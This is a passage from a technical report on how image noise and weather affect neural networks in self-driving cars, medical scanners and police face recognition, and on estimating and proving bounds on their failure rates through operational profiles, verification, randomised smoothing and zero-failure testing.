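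The models did not become less confident as they became less accurate. Mammen and colleagues report the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA, this gap grew from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 in glare. The model got fewer than a third of the answers right in glare, but if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, compared with about 92% on clean images.

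Answering questions is very different from driving. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) instead tested the paths that such systems planned. It found that systems with a language model withstood most sensor corruptions better than systems without one, but were still not robust enough. This test also needs a black-image control, because a planner that always continues straight ahead would look robust on routes that are mostly straight.

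### Low-dose CT, moving patients and unfamiliar hospitals

In medicine, testers can often add noise to a scanner's raw measurements before software turns them into a picture. Halving the dose of a CT scan makes the noise in the picture about 1.4 times as strong, and quartering the dose doubles it. A tester can add enough noise to the measurements from a full-dose scan to match a quarter-dose scan, then rebuild the picture. This gives a clean and a noisy picture of the same tumour without exposing the patient to radiation twice.

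Patient movement during an MRI scan is harder to imitate. The scanner spends minutes measuring patterns of fine and coarse detail across the whole body part, then combines them into an image. If the patient moves halfway through, the early and late measurements don't match, and faint copies of bright edges, called ghosts, appear elsewhere in the image. Blurring a finished image does not reproduce ghosts, so a network could handle blurred images well and still mistake a ghost for disease. A better test alters the raw measurements partway through the scan, or uses scans of the same volunteers lying still and moving.

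Many scanners now use a neural network to build the picture, which adds another source of error. In 2020, Antun and colleagues reported that changes too small to notice could cause severe false patterns in pictures built by such networks. Small details, such as a tumour, could also disappear. Some networks even produced worse pictures when given more measurements, so a hospital cannot assume that a longer scan is safer. The researchers deliberately searched for the most harmful small changes, so their results show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary scanning.

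A change of hospital can increase a network's errors as much as visible noise can. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It was 0.93 for new patients from the same systems and 0.82 at another hospital, which means the network would rank such a pair in the wrong order about 7% of the time in the original systems and 18% of the time at the other hospital.

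Noise was not the only cause of that drop. The researchers found that networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common in one system than in the other, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital. Similarly, poorer photography was only one of several reasons for the lower sensitivity of the eye test IDx-DR in clinics. To measure how much blur contributes, a tester has to blur the same patients' images and change nothing else.

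### Blurred and distant faces

The National Physical Laboratory tested British police software only on sharp photographs. A tester could measure the effect of noise by shrinking, blurring and compressing the same photographs, then repeating every search at the same threshold.

In the laboratory's results, the older software missed 1% of people at a threshold of 0.8 when the photographs were sharp. If, for example, blur lowered the score of every correct match by 0.1, the software would find only the people who had scored 0.9 or more on sharp photographs, and it would miss 8%.

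A police force could get those matches back by lowering the threshold to 0.7. If blur left the scores of wrong matches unchanged, the share of searches for absent people that returned a match would rise twelvefold, from 2.7% to 32.6%. The lower threshold would put more innocent people at risk, even though the blur had seemed only to hide guilty people. Anyone testing how noise affects police software therefore has to report missed people and false matches together, at the threshold officers will use.

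Video tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show how much the setting affects face recognition. In results published in 2017, the best algorithm recognised about 94% of passengers at an airport boarding gate. Leading algorithms recognised between 36% and 87% of people walking through a sports venue, depending on where the camera was. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, so these percentages do not describe current products. The comparison also does not separate the effect of blur from the effects of lighting and head angle. But the large difference between cameras in the same building is a good reason to test each camera position separately.

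Testers can run such tests on computer-generated faces instead of collecting photographs of real people. They can generate the same face at many distances and levels of blur, and measure how quickly the score of a correct match falls. Generated faces are less suitable for measuring false matches, which depend on how many people in a real population look very alike. Unless the generator produces siblings and other lookalikes at realistic rates, the measured false alert rate could be far too low.

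### Training on noisy images

Training a network on noisy images can work very well for the kinds of noise in the training set. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe RoboDistill, a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR. They first trained its image network to rebuild clean images from corrupted ones with many patches hidden. On KITTI-C, this raised the detector's score in simulated rain from 56.8 to 86.8, close to its score of 88.1 on clean data. In strong sunlight, which had lowered the score less, it rose from 83.2 to 85.9.

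The corrupted training pictures had the same 27 types of corruption as the benchmark. The result is therefore good evidence that the network learned to cope with this simulation of rain, but weak evidence that it can cope with real rain. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to cope with other types, and training on several types could slightly reduce performance.

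Dong and colleagues tried several standard ways of altering training data, for both images and LiDAR, and found that they hardly improved performance under corruption. These methods were general and did not copy the test corruptions, which may largely explain why they helped less than RoboDistill did.

Even RoboDistill's training did not help with every kind of noise. RoboDistill scored only 53.2 on KITTI-C when nearby objects moved quickly enough to distort the data. Training also cannot replace measurements that the sensor never made, although it can teach a detector to ignore misleading data. When part of the LiDAR's field of view was missing, RoboDistill scored 47.3 on nuScenes-C, against 70.5 on clean data.

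Houben and colleagues describe two other uses of altered training images. Developers can erase random patches to prepare a network for partly hidden objects, or search for images that the network gets wrong and add them to the training data. Images found this way may not resemble any that the system will receive in use, so developers still need a separate test with realistic noise.

### Cleaning up the image first

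A developer can also denoise the input instead of changing the network. In medicine, denoising software can remove signs of disease along with the noise. A nodule 5 millimetres across covers about 40 of the 262,144 pixels in a typical CT slice. Erasing it would alter only 0.015% of the image and barely affect the average error per pixel, a common measure of denoising quality. The hospital should therefore count the nodules the network misses with and without denoising.

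Mammen and colleagues tested a related remedy that emphasises the parts of the picture that influence the model, as measured by the model's own attention. This recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 percentage points that Qwen3.5-9B lost to glare on NuScenes-QA.

The same remedy helped with some corruptions and hurt with others. On the theory questions, it raised Gemma4-E4B's accuracy by 3.0 points under motion blur and lowered it by 0.6 points in glare. On a small set of spatial questions, it raised the same model's accuracy by 8 points with dirt on the lens and lowered it by 14 in glare. That set has only 50 questions, so 14 points is seven answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B did worse on NuScenes-QA with the remedy in every condition, including clean images, where it lost 4.0 points. Losses on clean images matter if the remedy runs all the time, because most journeys take place in clear weather.

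RoboDistill includes a filter that separates fine detail, where much of the noise lies, from coarser shapes. Song and colleagues compared four standard versions of it, which scored between 79.7 and 85.3 on KITTI-C with thinned-out LiDAR data. They reported the detector's results on the same data. Choosing the best of several filters this way tends to make the final score slightly too high, and a fresh set of noisy data would give a fairer figure.

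### Larger networks and trade-offs

Networks have become more robust since ResNet-50, but a larger network is not always more robust than a smaller one. EVA-CLIP has more than twice as many parameters as DINOv3, yet its ImageNet-C score is much worse. The two also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The largest version of RoboDistill has 100 million parameters and the smallest has 15 million. On nuScenes-C, the largest scored higher than the smallest by 1.0 point in snow, 0.4 in fog and 0.3 in rain, but it processed 3.0 frames a second, against 5.8 for the smallest. A car travelling at 60 km/h would cover 5.6 metres between frames with the largest version and 2.9 metres with the smallest. The extra delay could easily do more harm than the 0.4-point gain in fog would prevent. Both frame rates are for a data-centre chip, so they would differ in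 a car.

A new detector design can also handle some kinds of noise better and others worse. *MambaFusion* (2026) compares a new camera and LiDAR detector with an earlier one, RoboFusion. The new detector scored 8.4 points higher under camera noise and 1.7 higher in rain, but 0.5 lower in fog and 1.9 lower in snow. An operator might therefore reasonably prefer the new detector in Phoenix but not in Oslo, where snow is common.

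Dong and colleagues found a larger trade-off between two older designs. Camera noise lowered FUTR3D's score by 12.9% and TransFusion's by only 2.5%. But when the correction for the car's movement was slightly wrong, FUTR3D scored 31.9 and TransFusion 9.0. FUTR3D relies more on its cameras, so camera noise affects it more and distorted LiDAR data affect it less. The average scores over all corruptions, 57.0 for FUTR3D and 58.7 for TransFusion, don't show this difference.

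### Simulated fog and real fog

The severity levels in these benchmarks have no physical units. Song and colleagues point out that levels one to five do not correspond to particular amounts of snowfall or visibility distances. A manufacturer whose car must work at visibilities down to 60 metres therefore cannot tell which level of simulated fog to use. The human-based limits of Hu and colleagues do not specify a visibility distance either.

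Two simulations of the same lighting condition can also give very different results. Using images from nuScenes, Dong and colleagues found that simulated strong sunlight had no effect on the camera detector BEVFormer. Mammen and colleagues also used nuScenes images, but found that glare, simulated as a bright patch at a random place in the picture, was the most harmful corruption for three of their five models. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also simulated glare differently, so a requirement should name the simulation that testers must use.

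Dong and colleagues checked their simulated weather against real data and found that detectors performed consistently on both. This supports using the benchmark to compare detectors, but it is weaker evidence that the scores match performance in real weather, because a detector can rank first in both simulated and real fog and still miss twice as many cars in real fog. The scores also cover only one corruption at a time.

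Recordings of real bad weather often come from a different city, car and sensor than the clear-weather data, so a lower score may have little to do with the weather. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) trains a detector on clean data and sensibly tests it in both ways, first on simulated rain, fog and sunlight, then on 442 samples of real fog. The dataset that supplied the real samples also includes 1,500 recorded in a fog chamber, where researchers can change the fog while keeping the scene and the sensors the same.

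### From a benchmark score to missed pedestrians

Averaging over severities can hide the point at which a detector stops working. Focals Conv's fog score of 44.6 on KITTI-C could come from scores of about 45 at every severity, or from scores of 80, 60, 45, 25 and 13 as the fog thickens. In the first case, the detector would be poor in any fog. In the second, a manufacturer could use it in thin fog and have the car stop in thick fog. The average also gives each severity and each corruption equal weight, although thin mist may be far more common on the car's routes than thick fog.

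Average precision does not show how many objects a self-driving car will miss. It combines missed objects, false alarms and wrongly placed boxes over a range of thresholds, while the car uses one threshold at a time. A detector whose score halves in fog might still detect every other car but get their lengths wrong, or it might miss half of them.

The distance of the missed objects matters too. Suppose one detector finds 95% of pedestrians within 50 metres and 20% of those further away, while another finds 57.5% at both distances. If half of the pedestrians in the test are within 50 metres, both detectors find 57.5% overall. At 30 km/h, a car can stop well within 50 metres, so the first detector is much safer. To compare either detector with a tolerable failure rate, an engineer needs the share of pedestrians missed at each distance and severity, counted over whole encounters at the threshold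 the car will use.

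## Calculating or proving a bound on failures under noise

Benchmark averages ignore how common each kind of noise is, so an engineer needs another way to estimate a network's failure rate in use. The engineer can calculate the rate from separate measurements, or try to prove that noise within stated limits causes few or no errors.

### Adding up failures cell by cell

Dong and colleagues, the Liverpool group that combines hazard studies with fault trees (not the group that tested driving detectors), divide all possible inputs into cells. For each cell, the engineer estimates how often inputs from it occur and how often the network fails on them. The overall probability of failure per input is

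λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the network fails on it. The Op values together form the operational profile. Here is an invented example with three cells:

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3% |
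| Rain | 4.5% | 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% |
| Glare | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82% |

The total failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 3,300 images. Making the network perfect in clear weather would remove only 3% of the failures, while halving its failure rate in glare would remove 41%.

Errors in the operational profile matter as much as errors in the failure rates. If glare made up 1% of use instead of 0.5%, the total failure rate would rise by 82%. A car could therefore meet its limit in June and exceed it in December, when the sun is low, with no change to its network. Ignoring the profile causes an even larger error, since a plain average of the three failure rates is 1.7%, 56 times the true figure.

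The result is a rate per image, and errors in successive images tend to occur together. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the image in which an object first appears.

### From weather to pixels

The cells in the published model are much smaller than "rain" or "glare". Each one contains a single image and every version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than a set amount. Dong and colleagues make the cells small enough that the original image's label should also be correct for all its noisy copies. They choose the size by finding the two most similar images with different labels. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the largest permitted change is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures.

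To estimate how often each cell occurs, they place a smooth bump on every collected data point and add up the bumps. They then apply random noise within the cell and count the network's errors. If a cell contains no collected data, its correct label is unknown, so they use the label the network gives most often.

This works for simple data. In the paper's main example, the inputs are points in a square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. A grid of 250 by 250 cells covers the square, and evaluating every cell takes about 42 minutes. A similar grid for CIFAR-10 would have about 10^2,147 cells. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore evaluate only a sample of cells around collected images. They also use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers before estimating how common it is.

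### What the calculations gave

Dong and colleagues tested the full method on three sets of points:

| Data | Error rate on test points | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the error rate on them directly estimates the same probability, so the two columns should roughly agree. The method's treatment of empty cells is a likely cause of the gap. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method counts that answer as correct. The gap is also widest for the sparse data, which should leave the most cells empty.

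The published 97.5% upper confidence bound for the main example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This bound may be wrong, because the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, which would give an upper bound of 0.88%. The published bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Neither bound accounts for wrongly labelled cells.

For pictures, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack algorithm has altered:

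| Data and training | Error rate on test images | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on clean pictures but cut the estimated failure rate under noise by two-thirds. The estimate assumes random changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range at every pixel, which looks like heavy static. Which network is better depends on the noise in use, so a buyer whose camera produces clean pictures should prefer the one with ordinary training.

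The MNIST estimates are probably too low, because the sample of 70,000 cells is as large as the whole collection, which includes 60,000 training images, and networks make few errors close to images they have trained on. The formula for sampled cells also seems to count frequency twice. If an engineer draws cells at random from images collected in service, common conditions already dominate the sample, and the formula then gives them extra weight. In the three-cell example, this mistake would give a failure rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, less than a twentieth of the true rate. An engineer who samples from service data should use a plain average.

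The case studies also included two robots. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and a docking cage. For a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the average precision on test images from 98.8% to 80.1%, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. In another study, the model's estimate agreed with a direct count over 100,000 random samples. This is the most useful check in the paper, but it used a decision tree with 11 inputs, which is far simpler than an image network.

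### The assumptions behind the estimate

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions:

- The distance between images with different labels can be estimated from existing data.
- The collected data represent actual use.
- All inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates for different cells, and of frequency and failure, are independent.
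- When only some cells are tested, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

They concede that several of these assumptions may fail in practice. For example, developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object, so the data do not show how common each kind is. For weather, the assumption of an even spread is the most doubtful, because noise that changes each pixel independently almost never produces anything like fog.

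Even without these assumptions, the sum is correct for any set of cells that covers every input without overlap. An engineer can therefore use large cells, such as rain and glare, and measure the failure rate in each on real, labelled images.

### Proving that no input in a range causes an error

Formal verification aims to prove that a network gives the right answer for every input in a stated range. The range is usually all the images that can be made from one image by changing each pixel value by up to a fixed amount.

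Most tools calculate limits on the network's outputs for the whole box of possible noise. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, and noise lets x vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and y from 0.1 to 0.3. The neuron's output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool calculates such limits for each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no noise in the box can cause an error.

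The calculated limits are often too wide to complete the proof. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies in a range 0.2 wide, their difference is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The tool can split the problem and check each piece separately, but every round of splitting can double the work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with tighter limits that keep track of how neurons depend on the inputs. A tool can find a proof, find an input that causes an error, or run out of time without an answer.

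Naseer and colleagues used another technique, model checking, to find the 11% noise tolerance of their small leukaemia network. Their software started with a wide range of noise, searched for a change that caused an error, and narrowed the range until it found none. With 23 whole-percentage changes for each of five genes, there are about 6.4 million combinations per patient. The result does not cover fractional changes such as 10.5%. The search also revealed a bias, as noise was more likely to cause errors on the type of leukaemia that made up only about 30% of the training samples.

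A network may be safe even if a verification tool fails to prove it. Dong and colleagues ran such a tool on one cell for each of their four image networks, and it proved none of the cells safe. In three of them, random sampling put the failure probability below 10⁻¹⁸. They estimated such small probabilities by splitting a rare failure into a chain of more common steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Each figure applies to one image under evenly spread noise, so it is not a failure rate for real use.

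### How large a network the tools can handle

The verification competition gives a rough idea of the largest networks that researchers try to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 30 sets, and eleven teams entered 13 tools. The table lists some of the 2026 sets.

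| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Input values | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |
| Small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 |
| Small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |

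The table lists the networks that the organisers set as problems, and a tool may run out of time on many of them. The 18 VGGNet16 problems had a combined time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. Transformers, the design behind many recent image networks, appear only in very small versions. Meta's DINOv3, a vision transformer, is about 90,000 times as large as the largest transformer in the table.

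The noise ranges are also small. Tests on colour photographs often let each pixel value change by only one or two of its 255 brightness steps. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a well-trained ImageNet network for which more than 90% of the two-step ranges contained an error.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the one that reports an error has to supply the input that causes it, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds such an input. Rounding can also make two computers calculate slightly different outputs for the same input. A manufacturer that relies on a proof should have a second tool check it and make sure the proof allows for rounding in the product's hardware.

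### Guarantees for random noise

A guarantee that covers most random noise takes much less computation than one that covers every possible change. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, run the network on many noisy copies of an input and fit a simple shape, such as an ellipse, around the outputs. The network passes if the whole shape lies in the safe region, for example the region where the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "no pedestrian".

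The number of noisy copies they need is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p),

where ε is the permitted probability that the output for a new noisy copy falls outside the shape, δ is the probability that the guarantee itself is wrong, and p is the number of values that define the shape. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and p = 3, this gives 291 copies. Their example was a small network with five inputs and random weights. After 291 runs and about 15 seconds of calculation, they could state with 99.999% confidence that the output would be safe for at least 90% of noisy inputs.

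Network size does not affect N, so the method works for networks far too large for formal verification. A stricter limit requires more samples, and reducing ε to one in a million raises N to about 29 million. The guarantee applies only to the noise distribution that the engineer sampled, so a result from samples with only camera grain does not cover fog.

The choice of shape affects whether a safe network passes. In one of Anderson and Sojoudi's examples, the outputs could never leave the safe region, but the smallest circle around them extended outside it. Their method takes the safety limit into account when it fits the circle, so it could certify this network. An engineer who only wants to know whether the outputs are safe doesn't need to fit a shape. If all of 110 random noisy copies give safe outputs, the engineer can make the same 90% claim at the same confidence.

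Huang and colleagues use sampling to test whether the share of errors in a box around an image is below a chosen limit. They prove that an exact answer is impractical for large networks, but their sampling method works on networks with more than 100 layers. Their printed formula for the pass mark uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation. With a 1% limit on errors and an intended 1% risk of passing a network that exceeds that limit, the printed formula would pass a borderline network about 41% of the time.

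### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. It replaces the network's answer with a vote. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and chooses the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives this answer with probability p, where p is more than one half, no change shorter than

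σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. This is the flat-boundary formula from the start of the report, solved for distance. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of length 1.73, so the guarantee, with its radius of 1.16, does not cover it. Fog that lightened every value in a typical ImageNet picture by 0.1 would produce a change of length about 39.

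The vote takes a lot of computation. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the system needs at least 688 noisy copies, and the network must give the same answer for all of them. A car that took ten images a second would have to run its network almost 7,000 times a second. The network also has to recognise objects through heavy added noise, which usually makes it less accurate on clean images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of ImageNet pictures with a guarantee that no change of length up to 0.5 would alter the answer. The guarantee covers the vote rather than the original network, and it can hold equally well when the vote is wrong.

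### What a proof about one image says about fog

Huang and colleagues object that the ranges in formal proofs are too small for the real world. A raindrop on the lens or a change in the light can move an image outside the range, and the proof then gives no information about whether the network will still work.

Dong and colleagues suggest that such proofs can feed into their cell model. If a proof covers a whole cell, the failure rate in that cell is zero. If it covers part of the cell, the engineer can assume that the network fails everywhere else. (The paper's wording sets the failure rate to the share that the proof covers, but it should be the share left uncovered.)

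Using the unproven share of a cell as a bound on the failure rate works well with few inputs but badly with images. Suppose a proof covers 90% of the permitted change in each input value. With two inputs, it covers 81% of the cell, so the failure rate is at most 19%. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it covers 0.9^3,072 of the cell, or about one part in 10^141, so the engineer would have to assume a failure rate of practically 100%. For images, a proof is therefore useful in the cell model only if it covers the entire cell, and even then the cell contains almost no foggy images.

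A more promising approach is to define the range by the weather instead of by separate pixels. In a simple model of fog,

foggy value = t × clear value + (1 − t) × fog brightness,

where t is the share of light that gets through. A tool could try to prove that the network's answer stays correct for every t from 0.6 to 1. If the fog brightness is 0.9, a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 could rise to 0.42, a change of about 80 brightness steps. The tool can allow such large changes because a single number controls all the pixels.

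One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a similar idea. A network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which sets the vehicle's distance, and a second network examines the images. The tools have to check ranges of these five numbers instead of thousands of individual pixels. Such a proof applies to real conditions only to the extent that the images are realistic. The simple fog formula, for instance, treats near and distant objects alike, although real fog hides distant ones more.

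A proof of this kind covers only one scene, so the engineer has to repeat it for a representative sample of scenes. Suppose a tool proves the network correct for a realistic range of glare in 900 of 1,000 scenes. Counting the other 100 as failures gives a failure rate of about 10% in glare, before allowing for sampling error. In the three-cell example, glare would then contribute 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the total, twice what the measured failure rate gives. The engineer could reduce this figure by testing the 100 unproven scenes directly.

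## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A test without failures proves little if it was too short for failures to appear. Showing convincingly that a system's failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes millions of trials. Supporting a separate claim about its reliability in fog or glare can take far more, because such conditions are rare.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

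n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A system with a failure rate of p or more has at most a 5% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. An engineer whose system does so can therefore claim a failure rate below p with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, this rule gives 300 trials, and the exact number is 299. A car maker that allows one failure to brake per million encounters with pedestrians would need three million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every ten hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

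The 3 in the formula depends on the confidence level and on the number of failures. It falls to 0.7 for 50% confidence and rises to 4.6 for 99%. At 95% confidence, it becomes 4.7 if the test has one failure, 6.3 if it has two and 17 if it has ten.

A system's true failure rate must be far below the limit for the system to have a good chance of passing. A system with a failure rate of half the limit would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the limit would pass 74% of the time. If the developer restarted the count after each failure, even an unsafe system would eventually pass, so the developer should fix the length of the test and the permitted number of failures in advance.

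### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, an American research institute. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the estimated 2025 rate of 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles.

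In 2016 that distance was far out of reach, since Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now publishes driverless mileage for five cities, totaling 271 million miles through June 2026. The fleet drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

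Waymo has therefore almost reached the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that death counts, the required distance rises to 431 million miles. Leaving it out because the robotaxi was not at fault would be unfair to human drivers, whose death rate includes crashes that other people caused. But counting it in full would be too harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

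The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a fleet that drives only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers on those roads had half the national death rate, the required distance would double. Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. It has driven enough to analyse more common events. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had 58.

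Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives five billion miles as RAND's figure for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers. It objects that such calculations use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, and it matters little over five billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 43 deaths. More seriously, such a fleet would pass the five-billion-mile test only about half the time.

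### What noise adds

If a fraction q of miles are driven in fog, showing separately that the failure rate in fog is below p takes 3/(pq) miles of ordinary driving, because only qn of every n miles are in fog. With fog on 1% of miles, a company would have to drive 27 billion miles to show that its vehicles cause no more deaths per mile in fog than the US average for all weather. Waymo would need about 136 years to do this at 50 million miles a quarter.

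The task is easier if fog has its own share of the overall limit. In the runway example, fog occurred in 1% of taxi operations, and the system was allowed to miss a sign in 1.5% of those. Showing that it meets this limit takes 200 foggy operations, which the aircraft would encounter in about 20,000 operations across all weather. The overall limit of one missed sign in 5,000 operations already takes 15,000 operations to show, so showing the fog limit as well adds only a third to the number needed.

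Testers can also go to a foggy airport, where 200 approaches in fog might take only a few weeks. But the approaches have to differ from one another. If the result depends entirely on how thick the fog is that morning, 20 approaches on each of ten mornings count as ten trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%.

### How far simulation can stand in

RAND suggested supplementing road tests with simulators, accelerated tests and staged scenarios, according to GlobalSpec. A simulator can run three million foggy encounters without waiting for fog. However, the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to simulated fog, so the engineer also has to measure how often the simulator is wrong.

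The simulator would either have shown a real failure or missed it, so the real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of missed failures. To measure the rate of missed failures, testers can recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare the outcomes. If they recreate 3,000 encounters and the simulator misses no failures, that rate is below 0.1%. Simulating a billion more encounters could not bring the upper limit on the real failure rate below 0.1%, because only 3,000 encounters have been compared with reality.

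By this reasoning, simulation cannot replace most of the real trials, but it is a cheap way to find failures before anyone is at risk and to choose which conditions to test on the road. Its results are more convincing for well-understood physics, such as stopping distances, than for the appearance of spray on a lens.

Splitting a claim about two sensors into a separate claim about each reduces the testing needed. Showing directly that a camera and a radar both miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million encounters takes three million encounters, while showing that each misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes 3,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the same one in a million, but only if the sensors fail independently, and 3,000 encounters are far too few to show that they do.

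### The face recognition trial at Holyhead

In November 2025, the British government scanned the faces of ferry passengers at Holyhead, a port in Wales, to look for people wanted by immigration officers. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists eight deployments, which recorded 7,512 faces. The system raised two alerts, both correct, and one led to an arrest. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*, two police forces ran the trial with a target false alert rate of 0.1%.

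By the zero-failure rule, 7,512 faces without a false alert support a rate below 0.04%, which meets the target. This assumes that each face is an independent trial. The table's count of "faces seen" may include some passengers more than once. If it included everyone twice, the trial would cover 3,756 people and the limit would be 0.08%.

The Holyhead trial was too small to distinguish a good system from an excellent one. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* cites an earlier National Physical Laboratory test that found one false alert per 6,000 people, at a lower threshold and with a watchlist of 10,000. A system with that rate would have a 29% chance of producing no false alerts in the Holyhead trial. Evidence accumulates much faster on busy streets. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 40,766 faces and no false alerts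 in Manchester city centre on one day in December 2025.

The result is also weak evidence about any particular group of passengers. If a group made up 5% of the faces, the trial included about 376 of its members, and the upper limit on their false alert rate is 0.8%, eight times the target. The trial doesn't show how the system would perform in a crowd or in poor light either. The Home Office's policy advises even lighting, cameras at face height and a controlled flow of people, which are easier to arrange in a port than in a street.

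The trial did not measure how many wanted people the system missed. That would have required a walk-through by people on a test watchlist, and the published table contains no such result.

A further trial in February 2026 scanned thousands of passengers against a watchlist of 6,535 people and found no matches, according to The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026). That brought the total to more than 10,000 faces scanned and two alerts. Elizabeth Farries, a researcher quoted in the article, takes the results as proof that the technology does not work reliably in real conditions. As with the trial at London railway stations, hardly anyone on the watchlist may have been among those scanned, but critics can reasonably ask whether so few matches justify the scanning.

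### Patients with the disease

Only participants who have the disease count towards a trial's measurement of sensitivity. In the trial of the eye test IDx-DR, 198 of 819 participants had the disease, which is why the confidence interval around the test's 87% sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it would take about 800 people with the disease, or about 3,300 participants if 24% had it, as in the trial.

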